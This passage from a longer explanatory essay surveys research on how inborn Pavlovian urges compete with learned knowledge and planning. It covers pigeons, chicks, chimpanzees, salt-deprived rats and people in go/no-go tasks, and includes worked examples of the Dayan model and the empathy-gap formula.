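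Pigeons can sometimes hold back. Sanabria and colleagues later ran a version in which the light stayed on for a fixed time whatever the bird did, and saw much less of the pecking that lost the birds food. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the birds may have differed. Some rats approach the signal for food, while others go to the place where the food will arrive, and a flock of pigeons may contain both types. They reproduced both the earlier result and Sanabria's in a simulation by changing how strongly the key attracted the birds, but they adjusted the settings by hand, so their explanation of the real pigeons' behavior remains a guess.

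### Chicks that chased their food away

*An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986) describes a runway in which a hungry chick could reach its food only by walking away from it. A machine tracked the chick and moved the food cup in the same direction, twice as far. Suppose the cup is 10 centimetres in front of the chick. If the chick walks 10 centimetres towards it, the cup moves 20 centimetres and ends up 20 centimetres away. If the chick walks 10 centimetres away from it, the cup moves 20 centimetres and reaches the chick.

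Forty chicks had ten trials a day for ten days. For half of them, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking further than usual. They succeeded on well over 90 per cent of trials. The other chicks mostly chased the cup down the runway. They succeeded on 35 per cent of trials if only the cup moved, and on 22 per cent if everything they could see moved with it. When Hershberger switched the machine off, the same chicks reached the food almost every time.

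The chicks in the easier of the two reversed conditions improved and then got worse. A piece of shiny tape marked the spot where chick and cup would meet, and the chicks learned to walk to the tape, turn round and eat. As they became more skilled, they began to turn too early, and once they faced the cup they ran after it. Some walked away from the food, pecking at the wall, then suddenly turned and lunged at the food.

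One chick in the harder condition succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It walked sideways with its head up, apparently looking at the tape above the cup, and lowered its head only when the tape was straight in front of it. If it looked down at the wrong moment, it chased the cup like the others, though it gave up sooner. So it seems to have succeeded by keeping the food out of sight, without becoming any better at resisting it.

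On Hershberger's account, a chick that approaches food is trying to make the food look bigger, and its legs automatically do whatever normally has that effect. When the effect of walking is reversed, each step makes the food look smaller, which prompts more walking, as in a thermostat wired backwards. He did not see this as a conflict between an urge and something the chick knew. Dayan and colleagues classify the same chicks' behavior as Pavlovian approach. The results don't settle which explanation is right, but in both, the sight of food triggers an approach that ten days of failure do not correct.

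### How much weight does the urge get?

Dayan and colleagues proposed a simple model of the pigeons' difficulty. On each trial the bird either pecks or withholds, and the chance that it withholds is

p(withhold) = σ(μ[(1 − ω)(qN − qG) − ωv])

| Symbol | Meaning | Value after long training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| qN | stored value of withholding ("no go") | 1, because grain always follows |
| qG | stored value of pecking ("go") | 0, because grain never follows |
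| v | average reward that follows the lit key, which sets how strongly the key attracts pecks | equal to p(withhold) |
| ω (omega) | weight given to that attraction, between 0 and 1 | fixed in advance |
| μ (mu) | how consistently the bird follows the stronger of its two tendencies | fixed in advance |

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. It equals one half at 0 and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones.

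The term (1 − ω)(qN − qG) is what the bird has learned from the consequences of its actions, and it favours withholding. The term ωv is the inborn tendency to peck at something that predicts food. This tendency depends on v, which depends on how the bird behaves. A pigeon that withholds on 60 per cent of trials gets grain on 60 per cent of them, so v settles at 0.6.

With the learned values in place, the equation becomes p = σ(μ[1 − ω − ωp]). If μ is 5 and ω is 0.2, this is p = σ(4 − p), which gives a p of about 0.95. If ω is 0.8, it is p = σ(1 − 4p), and p is about 0.38. At ω = 2/3, the bracketed term is 1/3 − (2/3)p, which is zero when p is one half. Since σ(0) is also one half, the bird withholds exactly half the time whatever μ is.

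| Weight on the key's attraction (ω) | Share of trials on which the pigeon withholds (μ = 5) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.24 |

Every pigeon in the table has learned that withholding brings grain and pecking doesn't. The birds differ only in how much that knowledge affects their behavior. More practice won't help a bird with an ω of 0.8, because its stored values are already correct.

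Dayan and colleagues expect ω to be fairly high usually, since approaching signs of food has served animals well for most of their evolutionary history. In unusual situations where approach does harm, the animal would do better if some other process lowered ω. They suggest that this process is what people mean by the will, a faculty that lets effortful, goal-directed control override an easier response. A strong will in this sense makes someone better at getting the rewards they already want, without adding a motive of its own.

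Lowering ω also doesn't remove the urge. A bird with an ω of 0.2 gets grain on 95 per cent of trials, so the key has a v of 0.95 for it, compared with 0.38 for a bird with an ω of 0.8. The bird that restrains itself is therefore more strongly attracted to the key, because its restraint makes the light a better sign of food. Holding back despite that attraction would count as acting against an urge.

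If hunger makes food worth twice as much, qN and v in the equation both double, which has the same effect as doubling μ. Withholding then rises from 0.95 to almost 1 for a bird with an ω of 0.2, but falls from 0.38 to about 0.34 for a bird with an ω of 0.8. So greater hunger should help an animal whose knowledge outweighs its urges and harm one mostly governed by its urges. Breland and Breland's pigs got worse when they were hungrier, as the equation predicts for animals with a high ω, but nobody measured ω in the pigs.

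Dayan and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and did not fit it to data from real pigeons. It also leaves out planning, because qN and qG are stored values. Dayan and colleagues expect planning to resist the innate response better, since a planner foresees the lost food, and they suggest that the pigs' performance may have deteriorated as habit took over from foresight. Lesaint and colleagues' simulated pigeons do plan and can work out that pecking leads to no food, but they still lose almost half of the 50 rewards available in each session when the key's attraction is weighted heavily enough. Experiments are needed to show whether planning protects real animals more than habit does, and Dayan and colleagues propose disabling the brain areas that support one or the other.

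The strength of an urge may also depend on distance from the reward. Dayan and colleagues cite Wolfgang Köhler's observations of dogs with food on the other side of a bent fence. Dogs released far from the food ran round the fence and ate, but those released close to it ran straight at the food and got stuck. Chimpanzees apparently did not do this. The dogs could evidently solve the problem, but being near the food stopped them from using the solution.

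### When people win by doing nothing

People have an advantage over pigeons because an experimenter can explain the rules to them. *Action versus valence in decision making* (Guitart-Masip, Duzel and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments with a game that has four kinds of round. In two of them the player can win money, and in the other two she can only avoid losing it. Within each pair, the right move is to press a button in one kind of round and to leave it alone in the other. A picture at the start shows which kind of round it is. If people tend to act when they expect reward and hold still when they expect punishment, they should find it hard to win by doing nothing and to avoid a loss by acting.

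People who had careful instructions and plenty of practice chose correctly in more than 95 per cent of rounds of each type. In this setting, knowing the consequences was enough to stop the response. Some of the tendency remained, since people pressed more slowly in rounds where they could lose.

They did much worse when they had to learn the pictures' meanings by trial and error. They were better at pressing to win than to avoid a loss, and better at holding back to avoid a loss than to win. Some did substantially worse than chance when they had to hold back to win, much like the pigeons. The best-fitting model has the same structure as Dayan and colleagues'. It adds a fraction of the picture's value to the tendency to press, which makes pressing more likely when the picture predicts a win and less likely when it predicts a loss.

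The bias might arise because people learn more easily from rewards that follow an action, or because expecting a reward makes them act even when they have learned correctly. The difference matters for override because only the second involves a conflict between what people know and what they do. Vahedi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback*, tested 56 people and found that biased choice explained their results better than biased learning. Electrical recordings from the scalp showed no sign that the brain processed feedback differently after acting than after holding still.

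Vahedi and colleagues also tried to weaken the bias by delaying feedback. Half of the players saw the result of each choice after 0.5 seconds, and the rest saw it after 6.5 seconds. Earlier work had suggested that people rely more on conscious memory when feedback comes late, so the researchers thought the delay might make players more deliberate. The bias was robust in both groups.

Some people do overcome the bias, and their brain activity gives some hints about how. In the experiments that Guitart-Masip and colleagues review, people who learned all four rules of the game showed more activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, a region towards the front and side of the brain, in rounds where they had to hold still. Players who never learned all the rules didn't show this increase. Vahedi and colleagues cite several other studies that link the middle part of the prefrontal cortex to overcoming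 the bias. This evidence is mostly correlational, so it can't establish whether the frontal activity suppressed the urge or merely accompanied success.

In one experiment that Guitart-Masip and colleagues describe, people who took levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, showed less of the bias than people who took a placebo. This is surprising because dopamine invigorates action towards rewards, so raising it might be expected to make people even worse at winning by doing nothing. Dopamine also supports working memory, which may help people to remember and apply the rule. If so, dopamine both drives the urge to act and helps people to restrain it, which makes it hard to separate the brain's reward system from whatever opposes it.

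### Does practice weaken the bias?

*Overcoming Pavlovian bias in semantic space* (Ereira, Pujol and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can be trained out of approaching things that look rewarding, partly because researchers suspect that this bias contributes to gambling and drug-seeking. People practiced several versions of the button game for three days. In the most conventional version, 42 people became less inclined to press the button overall and scored more points. But they were still more inclined to press to win than to avoid a loss, and there was substantial evidence that this difference had not changed.

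Only one of the five experiments had a different result. In it, 26 people played a sheepdog that had to herd cartoon sheep into a barn. They pressed a button to choose either "chase" or "ignore", so both choices took the same physical effort. The bias was very strong on the first day, so it doesn't depend on having to keep one's fingers still. It had weakened by the second day and was undetectable by the third.

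The players' overall accuracy did not improve, though. They got better at the rounds where the bias had misled them and worse at the rounds where it had helped. This is roughly what would happen if training had lowered ω without teaching them more about the sheep. An inborn tendency can be useful, and someone who loses it may have to replace it with knowledge.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers tested 14 people, found the effect, and then tested 12 more, so even the combined sample was small. When the same players tried the conventional game afterwards, there was only weak evidence that their bias had disappeared there too. Versions that shared some of the sheepdog game's features did not have the same effect, so it isn't clear which combination of features matters. Five years later, Vahedi and colleagues still described the bias as generally hard to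 overcome.

### When acting makes a difference

Hayley Dorfman and Samuel Gershman proposed in 2019 that the brain adjusts ω according to how much control people have over what they get. People can learn the overall value of a situation quickly because they don't have to estimate a separate value for each action. Separate values take more experience to learn and are useful only if different actions have different results. When nothing a person does affects the outcome, she loses little by relying on the simpler estimate and the innate response that goes with it. In Dorfman and Gershman's experiments, people showed a stronger bias towards acting for reward when they had less control, which fits the proposal.

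Rigoli, Pezzulo and Dolan (2016), in *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour*, make a similar proposal for punishment. They cite a classic experiment in which some dogs could end electric shocks by pressing a lever, while others received the same shocks but could not control them. The researchers then put both groups in a new place where jumping would prevent the shocks. Only the dogs that had been able to control the shocks learned to jump. The other dogs may have come to expect that nothing would help, or the uncontrollable shocks may have made them freeze more, which interfered with jumping.

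In Rigoli and colleagues' model, planning loses influence to inborn reactions as a threat gets closer or harder to control. In one simulation, a rat sees a black signal before a shock. Pulling a chain prevents the shock one time in five, and freezing never does. The rat learns that pulling the chain is the better choice, but the shocks it still gets make the signal more frightening. The fear makes it freeze, which leads to more shocks. The pigeon's mistake partly corrects itself, because each lost meal makes the key a little less attractive. The rat's freezing reinforces itself, so a frightened animal can get stuck in it even after learning that another response works better.

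Something like this can happen to people. In an experiment that Rigoli and colleagues describe, participants had to press a button as a moving object crossed a target. When the object moved fast, they did worse if a mistake would bring an electric shock, especially if they were already bad at the task. Knowing the consequences seems to have made them clumsier. But these experiments and simulations concern fear, which may not respond to control the way an appetite does.

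### Sweets and numerals

It is hard to be sure what a pigeon or a chick knows about its situation. Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson got round this problem in 1995 by asking chimpanzees to choose between two amounts of sweets. Whichever amount a chimpanzee pointed to went to another chimpanzee, and the chooser got the rest. To get six sweets instead of two, it had to point to the two. Neither of the animals they tested could do this consistently. Both tended to point to the larger amount and so got the smaller one.

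Boysen and Berntson then replaced the sweets with Arabic numerals, which the chooser had already learned. The chimpanzee immediately did better, pointing to the smaller numeral and receiving the larger number of sweets. In 1996 Boysen and her colleagues tested five chimpanzees that knew numerals. None could maximize its reward when choosing between piles of sweets, but all five improved immediately when choosing between numerals.

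This is stronger evidence than any earlier case that an animal can know what to do and still fail to do it. The rule and the reward were the same in both versions, so numerals should not have helped the chimpanzees unless they understood that they would receive what they didn't choose. They seem to have understood this well enough to use it as soon as the sweets were out of sight.

It is less clear why numerals help. Looking unlike food may not be enough, because symbols don't protect against urges in general. Pigeons peck a lit key once it has come to predict grain, even though it doesn't look like grain. The pictures in the button game don't look like money either. In the sheepdog game, replacing actions with words didn't remove the bias, at least on the first day. Numerals may have helped because the chimpanzees had learned them as names for quantities, which let them compare two and six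 without becoming excited by the six.

Some apes can solve the problem even with real sweets. Vlamings, Uher and Call tested four species of great ape in 2006 and found large differences between individuals. Some members of each species learned to choose the smaller amount of food, and performance depended partly on whether they could see the food while choosing. The original chimpanzees' failure therefore doesn't show that all chimpanzees would fail, let alone humans.

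When numerals do help, they reduce the urge the chimpanzee has to resist. The successful chick did much the same for itself by looking at the tape above its food. Neither animal had to overcome a strong attraction when it chose. Similarly, a dieter may find it easier to decline a bun when she reads the word on a price list than when the bun is in front of her. That would be a benefit of thinking in symbols, but it doesn't show whether she could resist the bun once she had smelled it.

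### Losses that cut a plan short

Besides competing with a plan or a learned value, an inborn response can affect the plan itself. A planner has to leave some branches unexplored in the tree of possible futures that Dolan and Dayan describe. Researchers call this pruning.

In 2012 Quentin Huys and colleagues tested whether people prune sensibly. Participants learned to move between six locations, where each move won or lost a fixed amount, and then had to plan several moves ahead. They tended to stop evaluating a sequence as soon as they imagined a large loss, even when this cost them money because the best sequence went through that loss to a bigger gain.

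Suppose, with invented figures, that one route loses 70 points and then wins 140, for a total of 70, while another wins 20 points twice, for a total of 40. A person who thinks both routes through will choose the first. If she stops thinking at the loss, the first route seems to be worth −70. Stopping only some of the time can also mislead her. If s is the chance that she stops, the first route seems to be worth −70 + (1 − s) × 140 on average, which is below 40 when s is more than about 0.21. A planner who stops at the loss a quarter of the time would therefore tend to prefer the worse route.

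An ordinary dislike of losses could also make people avoid the better route. If losing 70 points feels as bad as winning 140 feels good, a route that loses 70 and then gains 140 seems worth nothing. But a person who felt this way would still take the route if the later gain were large enough. If it rose to 300 points, for example, she would value the route at 160. Someone who always stops planning at the loss would never consider the later gain, however large it was. Huys and colleagues found pruning over and above any dislike of losses, and it was stronger in people with mild symptoms of low mood.

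They interpreted the pruning as a Pavlovian reaction. On this view, people avoid a painful thought much as an animal avoids a painful place, and the reaction stops their thinking. It is harder to correct than the pigeon's peck, because the pigeon at least experiences the loss of its food. A planner who turns away from a branch doesn't find out where it leads, and may believe she has considered all her options.

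## Can an animal foresee the value of something it has never enjoyed?

A planner who has predicted an outcome still has to know what it would be worth to her. Usually she can remember. The dieter has eaten buns both hungry and full, so she knows how much better they taste before breakfast than after it. Her memory would be less help with a food she had always found disgusting, if her body had since changed so that she would now enjoy it. When researchers put rats in this position, some behaved as if they knew the food's new value, and others had to taste it first.

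### A lever that predicted disgusting salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used salt because laboratory rats have normally never been short of it. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson who worked with Berridge on rats without dopamine.) They implanted a tube in each rat's mouth to squirt liquid into it. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then the rat got a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea, whatever the rat did. Another lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before sugar water. A third lever predicted nothing.

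The 12 rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall when it appeared. Keeping away didn't prevent the squirt, so the avoidance was a Pavlovian response.

After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its liquid, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone. Together these produce the body's signals of a dangerous sodium shortage and cause a strong appetite for salt by the next day. The rats had never felt this appetite before. Robinson and Berridge then showed them the levers again without giving any liquid, so the rats could not learn by tasting that the salt would now be pleasant.

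If the rats' attraction to the lever had depended only on a stored value, they should have stayed away from it, because only new, pleasant squirts of salt could have raised that value, and they got none during this test.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared. Within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it, and one went to the spot before the lever came out. They pressed the lever over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Rats hardly ever press a lever they avoid, so this increase is from a very low base, and the comparison with sugar is more informative. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) describes how the salt lever had become nearly as attractive as the sugar lever.

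The rats approached the sugar lever about as much as before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the injections hadn't simply made them more active or more interested in levers in general. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that practice with the sugar lever may have helped the rats treat a lever as worth approaching, but this can't explain why only the salt lever became more attractive.

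The rats also seemed to look forward to the taste. Towards the end of the lever's appearance, more than 80 per cent of them stuck out their tongues or licked their paws, as rats do when they taste something pleasant. When the salt squirts returned later that day, the rats reacted mostly with "liking". Yet they didn't approach the lever any more eagerly than before, so tasting the salt apparently hadn't made the lever more attractive.

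Five days later, when the rats' sodium levels had returned to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the lever. They had not tasted the strong salt in between. Their most recent experiences of it had been pleasant, which should have raised the lever's stored value, so learning from them can't explain why the lever lost its attraction.

Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after a burst of activity, in separate rats. When salt-hungry rats saw the salt lever, Fos rose sharply in the nucleus accumbens and in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine cells. Salt hunger without the lever produced no significant rise in that part of the midbrain. Fos doesn't show how much dopamine the cells released, but the pattern suggests that the dopamine system responds to a cue's value in the body's present state as well as to what the cue has brought in the past.

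Twelve rats is a small sample, but earlier experiments supported the same conclusion. Rats that are made to need salt drink more of an almond or banana flavour that they once tasted with salt, and return to places where they found salt. Salt deficiency can kill, so an animal that had to discover the value of salt by trial and error might die first.

An inborn appetite overrode something the rats had learned. They did not need to plan for this, and their new behaviour was as useless as the old, because nibbling the lever brought no salt.

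### What did the rats need to know?

Before the salt-lever experiment, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues had proposed a formula for how a bodily state changes the pull of a cue. In the version that Robinson and Berridge use,

current pull = r + log κ + γV

Here r is the learned value of the reward the cue predicts, and κ (kappa) is the effect of the present bodily state. V is the stored value of whatever comes afterwards, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later events. If nothing important follows the salt, V is 0.

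When the rat is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and its natural logarithm is 0, so a lever with an r of −1 keeps a pull of −1. If the salt appetite raises κ to 10, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the pull becomes 1.3. The lever is now attractive, even though what the rat has learned about past rewards hasn't changed.

Dayan and Berridge also give a version that multiplies r by κ. Multiplication is a natural way to describe hunger, which makes good food better. But multiplying −1 by any positive number gives a negative number, so a positive κ could never turn disgust into attraction.

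Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that both versions describe the change without explaining how the brain produces it. The appetite has to change the value of the salt lever but not that of the sugar lever. A brain that had stored only −1 for one lever and 1 for the other could not tell which number the need for salt should affect, so the brain must also have stored which lever comes before a salty taste.

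Dayan and Berridge therefore argue that some Pavlovian responses are model-based, although researchers had usually assumed that these responses depend on stored values. The cue brings to mind a particular outcome, and the brain works out what that outcome is worth now. The model may be so simple that a rat could use it without searching a tree of possible futures. One possibility, which goes back to Pavlov, is that a cue activates some of the same sensory areas of the brain as the reward, and so takes on part of the reward's attraction.

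An animal can apparently foresee the value of something it has never enjoyed even without a neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that people rely on for complex planning. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 experiment by Wirsig and Grill in which animals without a neocortex still responded differently to what they had learned about salt once they needed it. So this kind of foresight probably has little in common with the planning a person does when considering her diet.

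Even so, the calculation requires a value for how good intense salt tastes to an animal that needs it, and the rats had no obvious way of learning that value. They remembered only how bad the salt tasted. The value most plausibly comes from the inborn circuits that make salt pleasant during a shortage, provided that those circuits can react to salt the rat merely expects.

### Rats that had to taste first

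Rats often fail at what looks like an easier version of the same problem. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes an experiment in which researchers trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned food pellets and the other a sugar solution. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, which ought to have made the solution the better choice. But the rats worked harder for it only if they had previously drunk it while thirsty.

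Psychologists call this incentive learning, which means learning by experience what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state. Bernard Balleine found the same need for experience when he changed how hungry the rats were. As *Animal emotion* recounts, he trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for high-protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution, neither of which they had eaten before. He then tested some of them hungry, when the lever no longer delivered food, and they pressed no more than the rats that weren't hungry. Rats that had tried one of the foods while hungry before the test did adjust how much they pressed.

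The problem also occurs in the other direction. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that rats trained to press for pellets while hungry keep pressing at the same rate when they are less hungry, unless they have already eaten the pellets in that state. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* extends the research to mice that became hungrier after training, though some of its groups had only five animals.

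These rats had been hungry and full many times, so the bodily state in which the researchers tested them was familiar. But they had never experienced this particular food in that state, and they didn't apply what they knew about other foods to it.

How much rats generalise seems to depend on how similar the new food is to a familiar one. Another laboratory repeated the hunger-to-thirst experiment with a weaker sugar solution and found that rats worked harder for it at once, even though they had never drunk it while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they diluted their own solution. They suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like ordinary water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty, so the rats had already learned what they needed to.

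The rats in the salt experiment may already have learned, in a small way, that salty things taste better when a rat is short of salt. Ordinary rat food contains some salt, and the rats may at times have been slightly short of it. Generalizing from mildly salty pellets to a liquid that had disgusted them more than 50 times would have been a large step, but the experiment can't rule it out.

Animals also do not always need to taste a food in a new state before they work more for it. In one experiment, thirsty rats learned to earn a sugar solution with one action and salt water with another. When the researchers made the rats hungry, they immediately worked more for the sugar. So although experiments commonly find that incentive learning is necessary, it is not required for every food and every need.

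### The lever and the flap

To get a pellet in these experiments, a rat had to press the lever and then push open a flap in front of the food. Balleine counted both actions. Rats that had trained hungry and were now full pressed the lever often but seldom opened the flap. Rats that had trained full and were now hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. None of the rats had encountered this food in their new state before.

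The full rats kept working for access to food but then didn't go and get it. Their lack of hunger had already changed how they behaved near the food, but not the action they took a few seconds earlier, whose only use was to obtain that food.

Balleine and Dickinson put rats off sugar water by making them ill. These rats showed the same pattern, avoiding the flap but still pressing the lever.

| What the rats learned in training | New state | Response in the test | Does it change before they taste the outcome in the new state? |
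| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lever comes before strong salt | Short of salt | Approaching the lever | Yes |
| Pressing or pulling earns a sugar solution, while hungry | Thirsty | Pressing or pulling | No |
| Pressing earns a new food, while full | Hungry | Pressing | No |
| Pressing earns pellets, while hungry | Full | Pressing | No |
| Pressing earns pellets, while hungry | Full | Opening the flap | Yes |

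In *Motivational control of goal directed action* (1994), Dickinson and Balleine explained the difference by distinguishing two ways a need can affect behaviour. A cue that predicts an outcome affects behaviour according to whether the outcome is relevant to the animal's present needs, even if the animal has never had that outcome while in need of it. But the animal has to experience the outcome in that state to learn the value that guides an instrumental action. The flap was close to the food and had become a cue for it, so the rat's present hunger controlled its response there. The lever was mainly a means of getting the food, so pressing it depended on what the rat had learned about the food's value.

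*Preference vs Aversion*, a set of teaching notes on the philosophy of behavioural science, quotes Dickinson's account of a personal experience that fits this explanation. He ate watermelon for the first time, then drank too much red wine and was ill. The next day he was thirsty and walked back to the watermelon stall. When he saw the red slices, "his appetite abated", and when he managed a bite, he found he couldn't stand it. He hasn't eaten watermelon since.

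His behaviour is puzzling if a person has only one set of preferences. If the illness had already put him off watermelon, he had no reason to go to the stall, and if it hadn't, he had no reason to be disgusted when he got there, since nothing else had happened to the fruit. His behaviour would make sense if his body had acquired an aversion that didn't affect his plans until he encountered a watermelon. He went looking for one because he remembered watermelon as refreshing, which it had been before his illness.

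### Why does being close to the outcome matter?

Dayan and Berridge suggest that a rat may use the same knowledge of the new value at the lever and at the flap, but trust it less at the lever. They draw on Daw, Niv and Dayan's idea that either planning or habit takes control, depending on which is more certain. A rat that is thirsty in the test may be able to work out that the sugar solution is now worth more, but it isn't very certain because it has never drunk the solution while thirsty. A habit's certainty doesn't fall when the rat's needs change, because a stored value contains no information about those needs. The habit therefore controls lever pressing until the rat tastes the solution while thirsty and becomes more certain of its new worth.

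A Pavlovian response avoids part of this uncertainty. The salt-hungry rat didn't have to judge whether its actions would bring salt, because the lever had always come before salt whatever the rat did. Its estimate of the new value may therefore have been certain enough to control its behaviour immediately.

A rival explanation puts the knowledge in separate parts of the brain. On this view, inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond to need and expectation together, so they treat salt the animal is about to taste as good when its body is short of salt. These circuits have no access to most of what the animal knows. They receive only a limited set of bodily predictions that other parts of the brain have learned to make, such as that the animal is about to taste salt or feel sick. This can be called the short-range account, because it holds that these predictions fade quickly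 when an outcome is more than a few seconds or a few steps away.

A more general signal, which estimates how good a thought or plan is overall, can account for outcomes much further in the future. It lets a person work for months towards something she wants. But the brain learns this estimate from past outcomes. If an animal has never experienced an outcome while in a particular state of need, the estimate can't reflect how that need changes the outcome's value, except by analogy with something similar.

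In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived just as it withdrew. The rats could therefore make a strong bodily prediction of salt, and their inborn circuits responded differently to that prediction when they needed salt. A thirsty rat, by contrast, had to press the sugar lever, walk to the drink and start drinking. On the short-range account, the rat knew what pressing led to, but the thought of pressing didn't produce a strong enough prediction of drinking to reach the thirst circuits, which could have made the drink attractive.

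Dickinson's walk to the stall has a similar explanation. When he thought about watermelon from a distance, he relied on a general estimate he had formed the previous afternoon. Seeing the fruit made him expect its taste, and that expectation brought on the aversion.

### What happens with a longer delay?

For the salt experiment, the short-range account predicts that salt-hungry rats should find the lever less attractive if several seconds passed between its withdrawal and the salt, even if they had fully learned that salt would follow. It also implies that rats shouldn't need incentive learning if pressing a lever squirted the new food straight into their mouths.

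Dayan and Berridge leave open whether the simple model behind Pavlovian responses can work across a delay or only for a cue that comes immediately before its outcome. If certainty is what matters, a rat that is sure enough of a new value should be able to respond to it despite a delay. The squirt in the mouth would be a useful test, because a rat that had never tasted the food in its new state might still be too uncertain to press.

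The difference between the lever and the flap fits both explanations. It may also be flawed as evidence about delay, because the flap may have smelled of food, which would have given the rats information they didn't have at the lever. Balleine, Dickinson and colleagues later addressed this more systematically, using a sequence of actions. Actions close to the food again adjusted more readily than actions further from it.

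Similarly, if a light comes before food and a tone comes before the light, making the food unpleasant reduces the response to the light more than the response to the tone. The short-range account predicts this, since the tone is a step further from the food. Dayan and Berridge mention another interpretation, that the tone triggers a learned response directly, without bringing the food to mind.

A 1968 experiment by Krieckhaus and Wolf at first seems to be evidence against the short-range account. Rats that became short of salt pressed a lever more if pressing had previously earned them salty water. They did not need to taste the salt again first, even though getting it took two steps, pressing the lever and then going to drink.

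Dickinson and colleagues investigated this result in the 1980s by giving rats both salty and plain water. Some rats earned the salty water by pressing a lever and got the plain water free, and for others it was the reverse. When the rats became short of salt, both groups pressed more than they otherwise would have, but equally often, so they weren't pressing more because they expected it to bring salt. Being in a place where they had tasted salt seems to have excited them, and pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do there. The result is therefore not a counterexample, and it shows how easily excitement can be mistaken for planning.

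Evidence about dopamine supports the idea of two routes from knowledge to action, but doesn't explain why there are two. Dayan and Berridge report that rats can learn a food's worth in a new state while a drug blocks their dopamine receptors. The pull of a Pavlovian cue, by contrast, weakens when researchers block dopamine and strengthens when they boost it.

The short-range account is harder to apply to people. Someone who has been ill after eating oysters may feel queasy when a friend suggests going out for oysters next week. Her stomach is reacting to a meal that is days away, so bodily predictions must sometimes reach much further ahead than the few seconds that seem to matter in rats. People may imagine a distant meal vividly enough to react as if it were close. In that case, the delay before an outcome would matter less than how clearly someone pictures it.

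### Do people know what they will want?

People can usually predict that they will enjoy food more when they are hungry. They are worse at predicting how much more, because their present state affects the prediction.

In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked employees of firms in Amsterdam to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. Some would get it late in the afternoon, when they would probably be hungry, and others just after lunch. People were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they expected to be hungry when they received it. But they were also more likely to choose one if they were hungry when they made the choice, although that hunger would not affect how they felt a week later.

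When the snacks arrived, Read and van Leeuwen let people choose again, and many more picked something unhealthy. This change is weaker evidence of a mistaken forecast than the effect of people's hunger when they first chose. People who predicted their hunger correctly might still have found a chocolate bar harder to refuse once they could have it immediately, whereas the first time everyone was choosing for the following week.

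The economist George Loewenstein calls such errors empathy gaps. Someone who is calm or full underestimates how strongly hunger, pain or craving will affect her later, and someone in the grip of one of these states has trouble imagining being free of it. With Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, he expressed the error as a weighted average:

predicted worth = (1 − α) × worth in the future state + α × worth in the present state

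A person with an α (alpha) of 0 predicts her future feelings perfectly, and a person with an α of 1 assumes she will always feel as she does now.

Suppose the dieter has just eaten a large breakfast, so the taste of a bun is worth 0 to her. Tomorrow morning she will be hungry and it will be worth 1. If her α is 0.4, she predicts that it will be worth 0.6. Breaking her diet subtracts 0.7, so she expects the bun to have an overall value of −0.1 and doesn't expect to be tempted. In fact its overall value will be 0.3, close to the 0.4 she assigns to walking past. She may still keep to her plan, but the two values will be much closer than she expects.

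The dieter's failure differs from the rats'. The rats had never drunk the sugar solution while thirsty, whereas the dieter has eaten buns on hundreds of hungry mornings and doesn't make full use of that experience. But both can know what will happen, whether that is the lever bringing sugar water or passing the bakery at half past eight, and still be wrong about what the outcome is worth.

More accurate planning wouldn't correct either mistake by itself, because a model of which events follow which doesn't include how good those events are. The salt-hungry rats probably got that information from inborn circuits that responded to a taste they expected, while most of the rats that pressed levers got it by trying the food. *On the origin of the reward function*, a review of where an animal's rewards come from, likewise treats food as innately rewarding but gives learning a key role in establishing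 when a particular outcome is worth having.

People can also learn from what others tell them. A patient whose doctor says she is dangerously low on sodium can buy salty food before she feels any appetite for it. She doesn't need to foresee that it will taste good, because she already wants to stay alive.

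## Can thinking change what is rewarding?

A patient who buys salty food because her doctor told her to has a reason to eat it, even if it doesn't appeal to her. The dieter outside the bakery has a good reason not to eat the bun, but it appeals to her anyway. If she could make it less appealing by thinking about it differently, her urge to eat it would be weaker.

Psychologists have tested many ways of using thought to change what people find rewarding, and their main difficulty is measurement. Researchers can count how often a rat presses a lever, but experiments on thought often rely on asking people how much they want something. People may say they want it less because they suspect the experimenter hopes they will.

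### Marshmallows as clouds

In the late 1960s, the psychologist Walter Mischel began testing how long children would wait for a treat. In *Cognitive and Attentional Mechanisms in Delay of Gratification*, Mischel, Ebbesen and Zeiss (1972) offered preschool children two treats. A child could have the one she liked less at any time, or wait for the one she preferred without knowing how long it would take. Children waited much longer when a toy or their own pleasant thoughts distracted them from the treats.

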